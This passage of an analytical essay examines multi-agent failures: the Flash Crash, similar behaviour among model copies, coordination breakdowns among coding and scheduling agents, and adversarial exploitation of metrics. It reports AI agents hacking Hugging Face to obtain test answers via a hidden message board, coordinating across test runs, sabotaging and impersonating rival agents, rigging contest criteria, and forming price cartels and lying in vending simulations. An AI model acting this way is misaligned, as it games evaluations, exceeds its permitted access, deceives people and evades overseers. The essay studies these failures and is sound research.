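Manheim mentions the case alongside threshold failure, but it has no threshold, since the growth rate was the same at $100 as at $10 million. The case is more like that of the two navigation apps, whose combined corrections made the error grow every round, although either app alone would have settled.

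### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no news could explain the movement and that most observers attributed it to causes inside the market. According to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the major indices were already down more than 4% before they plunged a further 5–6%.

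American regulators traced the crash to one trader's attempt to hedge a position by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader's program sent sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In effect, it used volume to measure how much the market could absorb.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and began passing them back and forth. In about 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, but their net purchases were only about 200, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have allowed the selling program to sell about 2,400 more contracts in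 the following minute, though the firms had taken only about 200 off the market. Volume was supposed to measure the market's capacity to absorb sales, but it rose as that capacity ran out. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' conclusion that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

The high-frequency programs did not have to malfunction for the crash to happen. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared that day's transaction records with those of the previous three days and found that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The same behaviour had done no visible harm earlier in the week but was part of Thursday's crash. The trader behind the selling program best fits Manheim's definition of a failing agent, because it was selling as prices fell and its own orders were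 adding to the fall.

Five years later, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), one of the two agencies behind the official report, accused the trader Navinder Sarao of placing large sell orders that he never meant to fill. According to its complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, these orders "directly contributed" to the crash. If so, part of the episode would count as input spoofing, because Sarao would have been feeding other traders false evidence. Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They instead blame that day's market conditions together with the large sell order.

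The two positions can be partly reconciled, since an order can contribute to a crash that it could not have caused alone. The evidence for the sell order is stronger, because Aldrich and colleagues reached the same conclusion as the regulators' first investigation. In either account, the damage depended on how other programs reacted. An unfilled order can move a price only by changing what others do, and selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume would have done far less harm if volume had reflected real demand.

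### Copies of one model

Profnath and bordeebook at least followed different rules. Developers now often run many copies of the same language model, and copies tend to make the same choice at the same time. This matters a great deal in a system with a threshold. In the example with five agents, the goal collapsed once three of them had raised their x. If each has a 20% chance of doing so and they decide independently, the chance that three or more do it is about 6%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 20%.

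The gap between independent agents and copies widens as the number of agents grows. If the threshold is thirty out of fifty agents moving, independent agents would cross it less than once in a billion tries, while the chance for perfect copies is still 20%. A large group of independent agents behaves predictably because individual quirks average out, which doesn't happen in a group of copies. Piliouras and Yu's proof of chaos also relies on identical agents, since every learner in it starts from the same model with the same learning rate.

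Real copies are not perfectly alike, because each works from its own context, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how similarly they can act. Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together in a shared code repository. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents built on one model came online at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to make something impressive on its own, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though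 they could have talked to each other.

A shared branch name is a nuisance at worst, but Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma came closer to a real failure. The agents were copies and could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. This ruined their rewards, because defecting only helps against players who cooperate. Their similarity could in theory have helped them cooperate, but they evidently did not take it into account. Similar agents can also overload a shared resource, such as a queue for computing jobs, if they all decide to claim it at once.

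Anthropic gives few details of these experiments, such as how many times the agents played the dilemma. It expects less uniformity in practice, because agents will have different histories and tasks and will not all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

In incidents outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents act alike because they share a model and a situation or because they copy each other. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. As Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents used file names in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board, where they shared ways of breaking in. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were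 doing the same. In its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, using public code repositories. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

In both incidents, agents saw what earlier agents had left behind, much as one app's forecast ends up in another app's data. Anderson cautions that an OpenAI agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so agents may have taken methods and excuses from the board more than motives. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals. The 18 matching branch names are clearer evidence for the effect of similarity alone, because those agents had all just started and had little opportunity to copy anyone.

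Anderson worries more about the two causes combined. Many copies of a model may work in the same place, such as an AI company's main code repository, and something there might make them all misbehave at once. Testing one copy elsewhere would not reveal the problem. Direct spread between agents seems more manageable for now. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found such spread easy to mitigate, but suspects that the ideas most likely to spread in a real group of agents are hard to simulate.

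## Coordination failure among agents with compatible goals

In a coordination failure, the agents interfere with each other and miss an outcome that would have satisfied all of them. This differs from accidental steering, where the agents' actions do harm only because they add up.

Suppose two colleagues want to talk at three o'clock. If one waits in a meeting room and the other on a video call, they have followed incompatible conventions, either of which would have worked if both had used it. If they spend most of the hour arguing over whose topic comes first, they are competing for a limited resource, the hour. If each cancels because they think the other would rather not meet, they fail to meet because neither knows what the other wants.

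### Incompatible conventions

An agent that has learned one convention may coordinate badly with a partner that follows another. Researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 to make driving decisions. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The result shows that two agents can each learn a good rule and coordinate worse because of it. It doesn't show how often such clashes would arise on real roads, because the researchers built the clash into the training.

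Agents can also clash without any such training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog hidden from Bob by a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Together they gain 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning on a light or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score, or she can remove the wall so Bob can look, which takes 5 points off. Either player can also quit for a point or less. They would score 10 every time if both took "light on" to mean cat, or if both took it to mean dog. But they cannot agree on a code beforehand, so their best choice is to remove the wall and score 5.

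Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, recognised that any code was arbitrary, and still chose "light on" for cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that "light on" naturally meant dog. Some models that wrote programs to play the game relied on alphabetical order, which would fail if one of them read the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

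Copies of the same model had trouble too. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast ended with zero points or fewer in 53% of games, and two copies of GPT-5.2 in 9%. Across seven of the nine games that Hayler and colleagues tried, the failure rates for these two models ranged from 4% to 53%. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always chose the safe option, so a more capable model is not reliably a better partner.

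A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions reduced the failure rate in the cat-and-dog game to zero for both GPT-5.2 and Grok. But it also made both models too cautious in a similar ten-round game, where Alice and Bob can settle on a code early and use it for the remaining rounds. Without the instruction, Grok averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 83, but with it both took the safe 50.

A cautious convention can cause a coordination failure when both agents follow it. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Yielding works well with human drivers who then go first, but two cars that both yield get stuck. In a text version of the passage, copies of GPT-5.2 or Grok failed in at most 2% of games, so this problem may be easier for language models than agreeing on a code.

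Agents coordinate much better when the situation favours one answer. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation* (2026), teams had to divide a set of goals among their members without negotiating. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of their conflicts in the first round, probably because some ways of dividing the goals let the team finish sooner than others. With the two Llama models, however, the teams took longer on average than a simple greedy rule that used no language model.

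### Contention for resources

Manheim models contention as bidding for a fixed resource. Agent i spends cᵢ and receives the share

Rᵢ = cᵢ / Σcⱼ

Money spent on bidding is no longer available for using the resource. To see how much is lost, suppose the whole resource is worth V to any agent, a part of it is worth the same part of V, and each agent cares only about what it receives minus what it spends:

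payoff = V × cᵢ / Σcⱼ − cᵢ

An agent gains by raising its bid as long as an extra dollar increases the value of its share by more than a dollar. With n identical agents, this stops when each spends

c = V(n − 1)/n²

and all of them together spend V(n − 1)/n.

Manheim's example is research funding. Suppose a $1 million fund is divided among research groups in proportion to the work they put into their applications. With two groups, each spends $250,000 to receive $500,000, and half the fund's value is lost. With ten, each spends $90,000 to receive $100,000, and 90% is lost. If all ten had spent a tenth as much, each would still have received $100,000 but kept $91,000 of it instead of $10,000.

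Manheim calls this "unintended" contention and attributes it to a conflict that neither side anticipates. But the formula assumes that every group predicts the others' bids exactly. A group that cut its own spending to $9,000 while the others stayed at $90,000 would receive about $11,000 and keep about $2,000. Like the ten skippers, the groups need a binding rule rather than better foresight. Manheim, citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, says people can create such a rule only if they notice the conflict and are able to devise a reliable mechanism.

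Agents spend the same total whatever the price of a request, so they make more requests when the price falls. Ten agents competing for a $100 prize would make a total of 90 requests at a dollar each, but 900,000 at a hundredth of a cent each. This may help explain why agents made so many requests when Anthropic asked them to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic gives these figures for that run only and does not say how many jobs an orderly queue would have handled, so the size of the loss is unclear.

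Agents competing for a shared resource can also deplete it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents shared an electricity reserve, and each had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running but did not mention preserving the reserve. The agents drew the reserve below a sustainable level, which later reduced their own supply.

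### Agents that do not know they agree

Manheim has a second version of the model, "unnecessary" contention, in which all agents have identical reward functions. He says that they still overspend "even though all goals are shared". Whether this is right depends on what sharing a goal means. Ten groups that each want money for their own research have the same kind of goal, but each wants a different group to get the money, so the calculation above applies unchanged. Suppose instead that they all want a vaccine and don't care who finds it. If every group would use the money equally well, they all have the payoff

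G = V − Σcⱼ

Every dollar spent on bidding lowers G by a dollar, so each group should bid nothing and accept any split, such as equal shares.

If the goals are fully shared and everyone knows it, the contention disappears, but it returns when the agents are unsure of each other. Suppose two groups both want the vaccine, but each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other would spend its share on something useless. Keeping a dollar from the other group is then worth 20 cents, so each bids as if the fund were worth $200,000. If each expects the other to bid the same amount either way, each spends $50,000, and together they waste $100,000 even though they want the same thing. Agents with a common goal can also misjudge who would use the resource best. Manheim notes that a less capable agent can harm its own goal by winning a resource and using it badly.

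Agents might avoid coordination failures by telling each other what they want. Manheim is pessimistic about this, writing that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", and he cites a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973. Gibbard proved that if a voting rule allows at least three results, leaves nothing to chance and does not let one voter dictate the result, then some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

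Suppose five friends vote on where to have dinner. Two want pizza, two want sushi, and the fifth likes curry best and sushi second. If she votes for curry, pizza and sushi tie and she may end up with pizza, so she does better to vote for sushi, which then wins. The vote was open to manipulation, but the friends still ended up at the same restaurant. If all five had wanted curry, none of them could have gained by lying.

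Gibbard's theorem therefore shows only that when goals partly conflict, no voting rule of this kind can guarantee that agents report them honestly. It does not rule out coordination. Manheim adds that coordination mechanisms can sometimes be designed to resist exploitation, which fits the theorem better than his more general claim. In experiments, communication often helps agents with compatible goals only a little, although it should help them a great deal because they have less reason to mislead each other.

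### Two agents in one codebase

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate requests from different users of the same software. In some pairs of requests, both agents had to change the same code. For example, if one user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalisation and another wants the option of descending order, both agents rewrite the same line. In other pairs, the two pieces of new code had to work together. Mediratta and colleagues checked that both requests in every pair could be satisfied together. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both users when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

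| Set-up | Requests that change the same code | Requests that must work together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that know the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents that can send messages and see both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 77% |

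A lack of coding skill explains little of the gap between one agent and two. On requests that changed the same code, two agents succeeded only 38% of the time, even when each could check its work against the tests for its own request, while a single agent with all the tests succeeded 98% of the time. In 58% of the failures on such requests, each half worked on its own but no way of combining them worked. Where the two pieces had to work together, 53% of failures came from code that combined without an error but had a mismatched name or data format, which is another clash of conventions.

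Whether each agent can see the other user's request seems to matter most. On requests that changed the same code, agents that could talk and see both requests recovered 40 of the 46 percentage points lost, while agents that could only talk recovered 4. Mediratta and colleagues also told the agents that saw both requests to solve both problems together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing both requests. Each agent may in effect have done both jobs, and the pair used 2.7 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the single agent.

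Agents that could send messages were free to tell each other about their requests, and they generally discussed the right topics. But they often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then did not produce it. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other. Taking turns worked much better than working in parallel and used about the same number of tokens, though waiting for each other would hardly be practical for a hundred agents.

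More information about the other agent did not always help. When agents taking turns could see the history of earlier edits, they overwrote the other agent's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% when they could not. They tended to compare the other agent's edits with their own request, treat them as failed attempts, and replace them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

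*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark, found a similar gap. It gave pairs of agents compatible features to add to real software and let them message each other. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents that began by sending a plan had conflicting edits in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the rest. But agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

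Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but the other carried on without taking it into account. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange information or answer questions. Many runs therefore failed even though the agents had communicated. Agents seem to act on a request from their user far more reliably than on the same kind of information from another agent. Khatua and colleagues suggest that this is because models are trained to distrust claims they cannot check. Such caution is sensible with an unknown user, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code usually cannot check what its partner has done.

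Whether agents pick up information at all can depend on a minor detail of the set-up. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that did not know about each other could find each other's intermediate results in a store that the researchers had described to each agent as its own. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra coordinated through the store in 50 of 50 simulated worlds. When the researchers changed an ordinary workspace instruction, which affected whether the agents looked at the store again, the agents coordinated in 1 of 50.

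### Larger teams

In a small test on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. This fall is steeper than the added work alone would explain. If each agent had a fixed, independent chance of doing its part, the two-agent result would imply 57% success with three agents and 47% with four. If instead each pair of agents had a fixed, independent chance of coordinating successfully, it would imply 32% with three agents, which form three pairs, and 10% with four, which form six. The observed rates lie between these predictions, as one would expect if some of the difficulty comes from the agents' own work and some from coordination between them.

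In later versions of the game-building experiment that had produced 18 identical branch names, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours each. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes merged into the main code fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

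The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing a lot of work on shared files. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, whichever model built them, so the acceptance rate was a poor measure of game quality.

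Large teams do better when their members don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Without those, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. So the forum did little to improve efficiency within the same search area, but coordination did not reduce it either, because an agent that misses a flaw does not break anyone else's work.

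Even a simple task can fail when agents must agree on one answer. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), honest agents with access to their users' calendars had to arrange a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. A single agent with all the calendars could have found a time. When GPT-5.4 ran every agent and each conversation was separate, 50% of runs succeeded with three assistants and 20% with seven. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the professor's agent instead, every run with three or more assistants failed, because it asked everyone for their free times but could not combine answers from separate conversations. Letting it see all its conversations together raised its success rate with seven assistants from 0% to 90%. Each set-up had only ten runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

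A group chat needed far fewer messages but created a new problem, because the agents wrote their replies at the same time. Chugh and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Alice proposes Tuesday and Cara asks for Wednesday. The others switch to Wednesday just as Cara accepts Tuesday. They are all trying to be accommodating, but they have no rule about who moves first. Agents also lacked a convention for when to stop. One professor's agent and one student's agent, both using GPT-5.4, exchanged an average of 162 messages over a single meeting, many of them pleasantries sent after the booking.

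### Three agents, three languages

In another Anthropic experiment, the agents' goals were probably not compatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each rewrite the same Python program in a different language, without telling them about each other. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

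With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent first locked the others out and then undid the lockout. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

If the program can run in only one of the three languages, the three instructions cannot all be satisfied. Anthropic lists the experiment under "Incompatible goals", and it would count as conflict under classifications that separate miscoordination from conflict. But an instruction is only a proxy for what a user wants. If all three users mainly want a faster program and care little about the language, their goals are compatible and only their instructions conflict. The experiment does not specify whether this is the case. The requests that Mediratta and colleagues call "contradictory" are a clearer case of coordination failure, since each pair has a solution that satisfies both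 users.

Even after a truce, at most one of the three users can get the language they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and after it won, the other two abandoned their users' instructions. That may have been a sensible compromise or a failure to do the job, depending on what those users wanted. The sabotage is easier to judge, because it began with a mistaken belief that the others were hostile, and even agents whose goals really conflict would do better to reach the same settlement without first spending hours attacking each other.

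## Adversarial misalignment: exploiting another agent's metric

The Rust agent in Anthropic's experiment gained an advantage by choosing the criteria for a contest. In adversarial misalignment, the victim has already chosen its criterion, and an opponent that knows this criterion arranges the options to benefit itself. The opponent doesn't need access to the victim's code or data, and it may not need to lie.

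### Regulators and the people they measure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem using a regulator who steers a system by a metric and people who know that metric. They connect it to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more heavily people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts. Suppose a health department ranks surgeons by how many of their patients survive, and sends more work to the top-ranked. A surgeon can climb the ranking by turning away the sickest patients. The department's records are still accurate, but it is now rewarding surgeons for avoiding the people who need them most.

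In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the other side's interest in the metric by paying for it:

agent's goal after the reward = agent's original goal + regulator's metric

The name "cobra effect" comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim it. In the story, the authorities had not considered this possibility, and the country ended up with more live cobras than before. Manheim later did not count cobra effects among his five failure modes. He treated them as something that can set off or worsen other failures.

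His example from an automated system is an electricity market in which a program uses known criteria to decide which plants to run. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts, and the program buys the cheapest power first and pays every plant the price of the most expensive power it needs. One company owns two 40-megawatt plants that cost $20 per megawatt-hour to run. Its rivals offer 40 megawatts at $30 and another 60 at $90. With both of the company's plants running, the price is $30 and the company makes a profit of $800 an hour. If it closes one for maintenance, the program must buy some of the $90 power, and the company's profit rises to $2,800 an hour. The town's bill rises from $3,000 an hour to $9,000, although the program found the cheapest available supply both times.

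Manheim says the energy company Enron manipulated prices in this way. He calls the manipulation legal, though some of Enron's traders later pleaded guilty to fraud in California's electricity market.

### Steering a victim towards noise

Manheim's first toy model, goal poisoning, has a victim V that wants an option with a high true value x but sees only a score X:

G_V = x, M_V = X, where X is drawn from normal(x, σ²(y))

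G_O = −x, M_O = (X, y)

Here y is a feature of an option that determines how noisy its score is. The opponent O wants the victim to end up with a low x, and can see both y and the score. The victim just picks the option with the highest score.

An owner could keep closing mediocre restaurants and reopening them under new names. All their reviews would be honest, but each restaurant would have only a few, so occasionally one would get a perfect rating by luck. A visitor who sorts by rating would then find it at the top of the list.

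To put numbers on the damage, suppose there are 100 options whose true values are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. Without noise the victim gets the best of them, worth about 2.5 on average. If every score has noise with a standard deviation of σ, the expected true value of its choice is

2.5 / √(1 + σ²)

With σ = 3, the winning score averages 7.9, but only a tenth of that is real, so the victim gets about 0.8.

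The opponent can do as much harm by making only a few options noisy. If ten of the hundred have noise of 3 and the rest have none, one of the ten scores highest about nine times in ten, and the expected true value of the victim's choice is about 0.7. This is slightly lower than before because the victim is in effect choosing the luckiest of ten options instead of the luckiest of a hundred.

A victim that knows how noisy each score is can protect itself by dividing the score by 1 + σ² before comparing. With ten noisy options, this restores nearly all of the 2.5, because a noisy option now has to score ten times as high as a clean one to win. But the defence works only while some reliable options remain. If all hundred are equally noisy, the division leaves their order unchanged and the victim still gets 0.8.

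Noise alone cannot push the victim's expected result below zero, the average for a random pick. To push it lower, the opponent must also fill the list with poor options. This may be why the opponent Manheim describes selects for low scores as well as high noise.

### Letting the victim do half the work

The second toy model, optimisation theft, goes back to Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for Campbell's law:

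M_V = G_V + X, M_O = G_O × X

Suppose a manager wants good proposals but is also swayed by polish, X, measured relative to the average. A consultant drafts the proposals and cares about G_O, how much each one favours her own firm. She submits those with a high M_O, the product of X and G_O. M_O is high for polished proposals that favour her firm, but also for rough ones that hurt it, since two negative numbers give a positive product. The manager throws out the rough ones, which leaves mostly polished proposals that favour the firm.

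Both papers state that G_O and M_O are uncorrelated over the full set of states when X is normally distributed with mean μ. They leave out a condition. If G_O and X are independent, then

Cov(G_O, M_O) = E[G_O² × X] − E[G_O] × E[G_O × X] = E[X] × Var(G_O)

The correlation is zero only if X has a mean of zero. If X has a mean and variance of 1 and G_O has a mean of zero, the correlation is 0.71. The consultant's rule would then serve her firm to some extent even if the manager chose at random, so Manheim's description of it as "purely parasitic" would be wrong.

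The model works as described when the mean is zero. Let G_V, G_O and X be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the manager keeps the better-scoring half of all proposals, their average polish (X) is 0.56, and the correlation between G_O and M_O rises from 0 to 0.56. If he keeps only the top 1%, average polish is 1.9 and the correlation is 0.93. A more demanding manager is therefore more useful to the consultant. The consultant also favours proposals with extreme values of X, so the manager's scores reflect more polish and less quality than they would without her.

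In both models the opponent has to know the victim's metric. Manheim notes that an attacker can often learn a victim's model by sending it queries and studying the answers.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The Go program KataGo chooses its moves largely by estimating its chance of winning. This estimate is its metric for the goal of winning, so an opponent can profit from positions where the estimate is wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find such positions. The programs could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see or change the network's weights. During a game they could only place stones or pass.

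Training the first program took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead at possible moves) by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against premature passing and trained a second program against it. This one lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. Training it took less than 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

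Both programs predict KataGo well but play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. The result supports Manheim's view that an accurate model of the opponent gives an agent power over it, but not his expectation that the simpler agent will be the one exploited. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which did not remove this weakness, perhaps because nothing in those games encouraged either side to try such odd moves.

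*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. All three programs in the table used 65,536 steps of search per move, about a thousand times the number KataGo needs to be superhuman.

| Defence | Games won by a program trained to attack it |
|---|---|
| Self-play that sometimes starts from hand-made examples of the ring attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender take turns training | 42% |
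| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The hand-made examples stopped the original attack completely, but further training of the attacker, using 8% as much compute as the defender, raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%. A different attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round contest when that program used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

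Defending against an attack that stays the same took little compute. In the nine-round contest, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders needed to respond. The attackers' advantage is that they can study a finished program, which no longer learns, for as long as they like. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker looks for weaknesses, but did not test any. Their attackers found variations of the ring attack that human players barely distinguish from the original and can answer just as easily, so the trained defenders had apparently learned particular examples instead of the general idea.

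### More recent games

Tests in other games still reveal weaknesses that ordinary matches do not. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact gap is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trained fighting-game agents that could defend against human attacks but lost fairly consistently to people who stayed defensive and used well-timed low kicks. Training against a varied population of opponents, one of the remedies Tseng and colleagues propose for Go, made the agents harder to exploit.

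When two players share a reward, an attacker can ruin the other's score just by refusing to play, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) rules out such sabotage by requiring the attacker to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. One policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an attacker constrained in this way, because it relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise. Conventions like this also cause coordination failures, but here the attacker searched for one to exploit.

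The Go attackers needed thousands of games and access to KataGo's network, but an opponent can also learn a victim's habits during play. In the earlier poker example, Ben's equilibrium strategy earns him $75 per hand on average whatever Ann does. If she always folds, he can earn $100 by bluffing with every losing hand, but this makes him exploitable too, because he earns only $50 once she notices and always calls.

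*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains an agent to adapt to its opponents in two very small versions of poker. The agent uses the history of earlier hands to exploit weak opponents, including types it never met in training, and plays more carefully when an opponent turns out to be strong. Pluribus beat professionals without adapting to anyone's habits, which made it harder to exploit but meant it gave up the extra winnings available against weak players.

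### Moving a price to trigger other traders

Manheim's financial example is momentum ignition, in which a trader makes real trades to provoke other people's programs into buying or selling. Suppose several programs buy whenever a share gains 1% within a minute. A trader buys 10,000 shares at an average of $100.50, which pushes the price from $100 to $101. The programs start buying and push it to $103. The trader sells at an average of $102 and makes $15,000, and the programs are left with shares that soon fall back to $100. If no program had reacted, the trader's own sales would have pushed the price back down, and the trader would have made nothing.

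The programs' data are accurate, because the price did rise. Their error is to treat the rise as a sign that other buyers think the share is worth more, which it usually is. The same trick would count as input spoofing if the trader used orders that were never meant to go through. Manheim writes that such exploitation already happens in markets, but does not estimate how common or costly it is.

### Language models that trade with each other

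Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to manage stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of which are adversarial. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

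A vending business that maximises its balance will pay almost any price for stock when its machine is empty, as long as it can still sell at a profit. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this by steering rival agents towards expensive suppliers and selling stock at a markup to those that urgently needed it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and the later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 partly explains this behaviour. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8.

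Anderson writes that the lying, cartels, threats and withheld refunds then disappeared. Andon Labs' account supports only part of this. Its testers found no deception by Opus 4.8. However, the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and frequently threatened a price war against agents that left the agreement. When it refused to collude, the reason seemed to be the risk of punishment more than ethics.

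Opus 4.8 was also much easier to exploit than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted prices about twice as high. Yet it beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests. As with KataGo, general ability did not protect it from opponents that exploited its weaknesses.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of training a model to resist adversarial agents, because Anthropic removed the business training at the same time and the two models differ in other ways. Long reasoning also caused part of the drop in profit, since Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs made it reason less, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and pushed out earlier events. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that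 removing the training also made the model more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

Learning to spot a supplier's bluff may well teach a model how to bluff, but a model that can spot bluffs does not have to bluff itself. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who was owed money. It did, however, take part in price cartels.

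Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training to improve business skills without the misconduct, but the next models did not show that it had succeeded. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a competing quote to get a lower price from a supplier and planning to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

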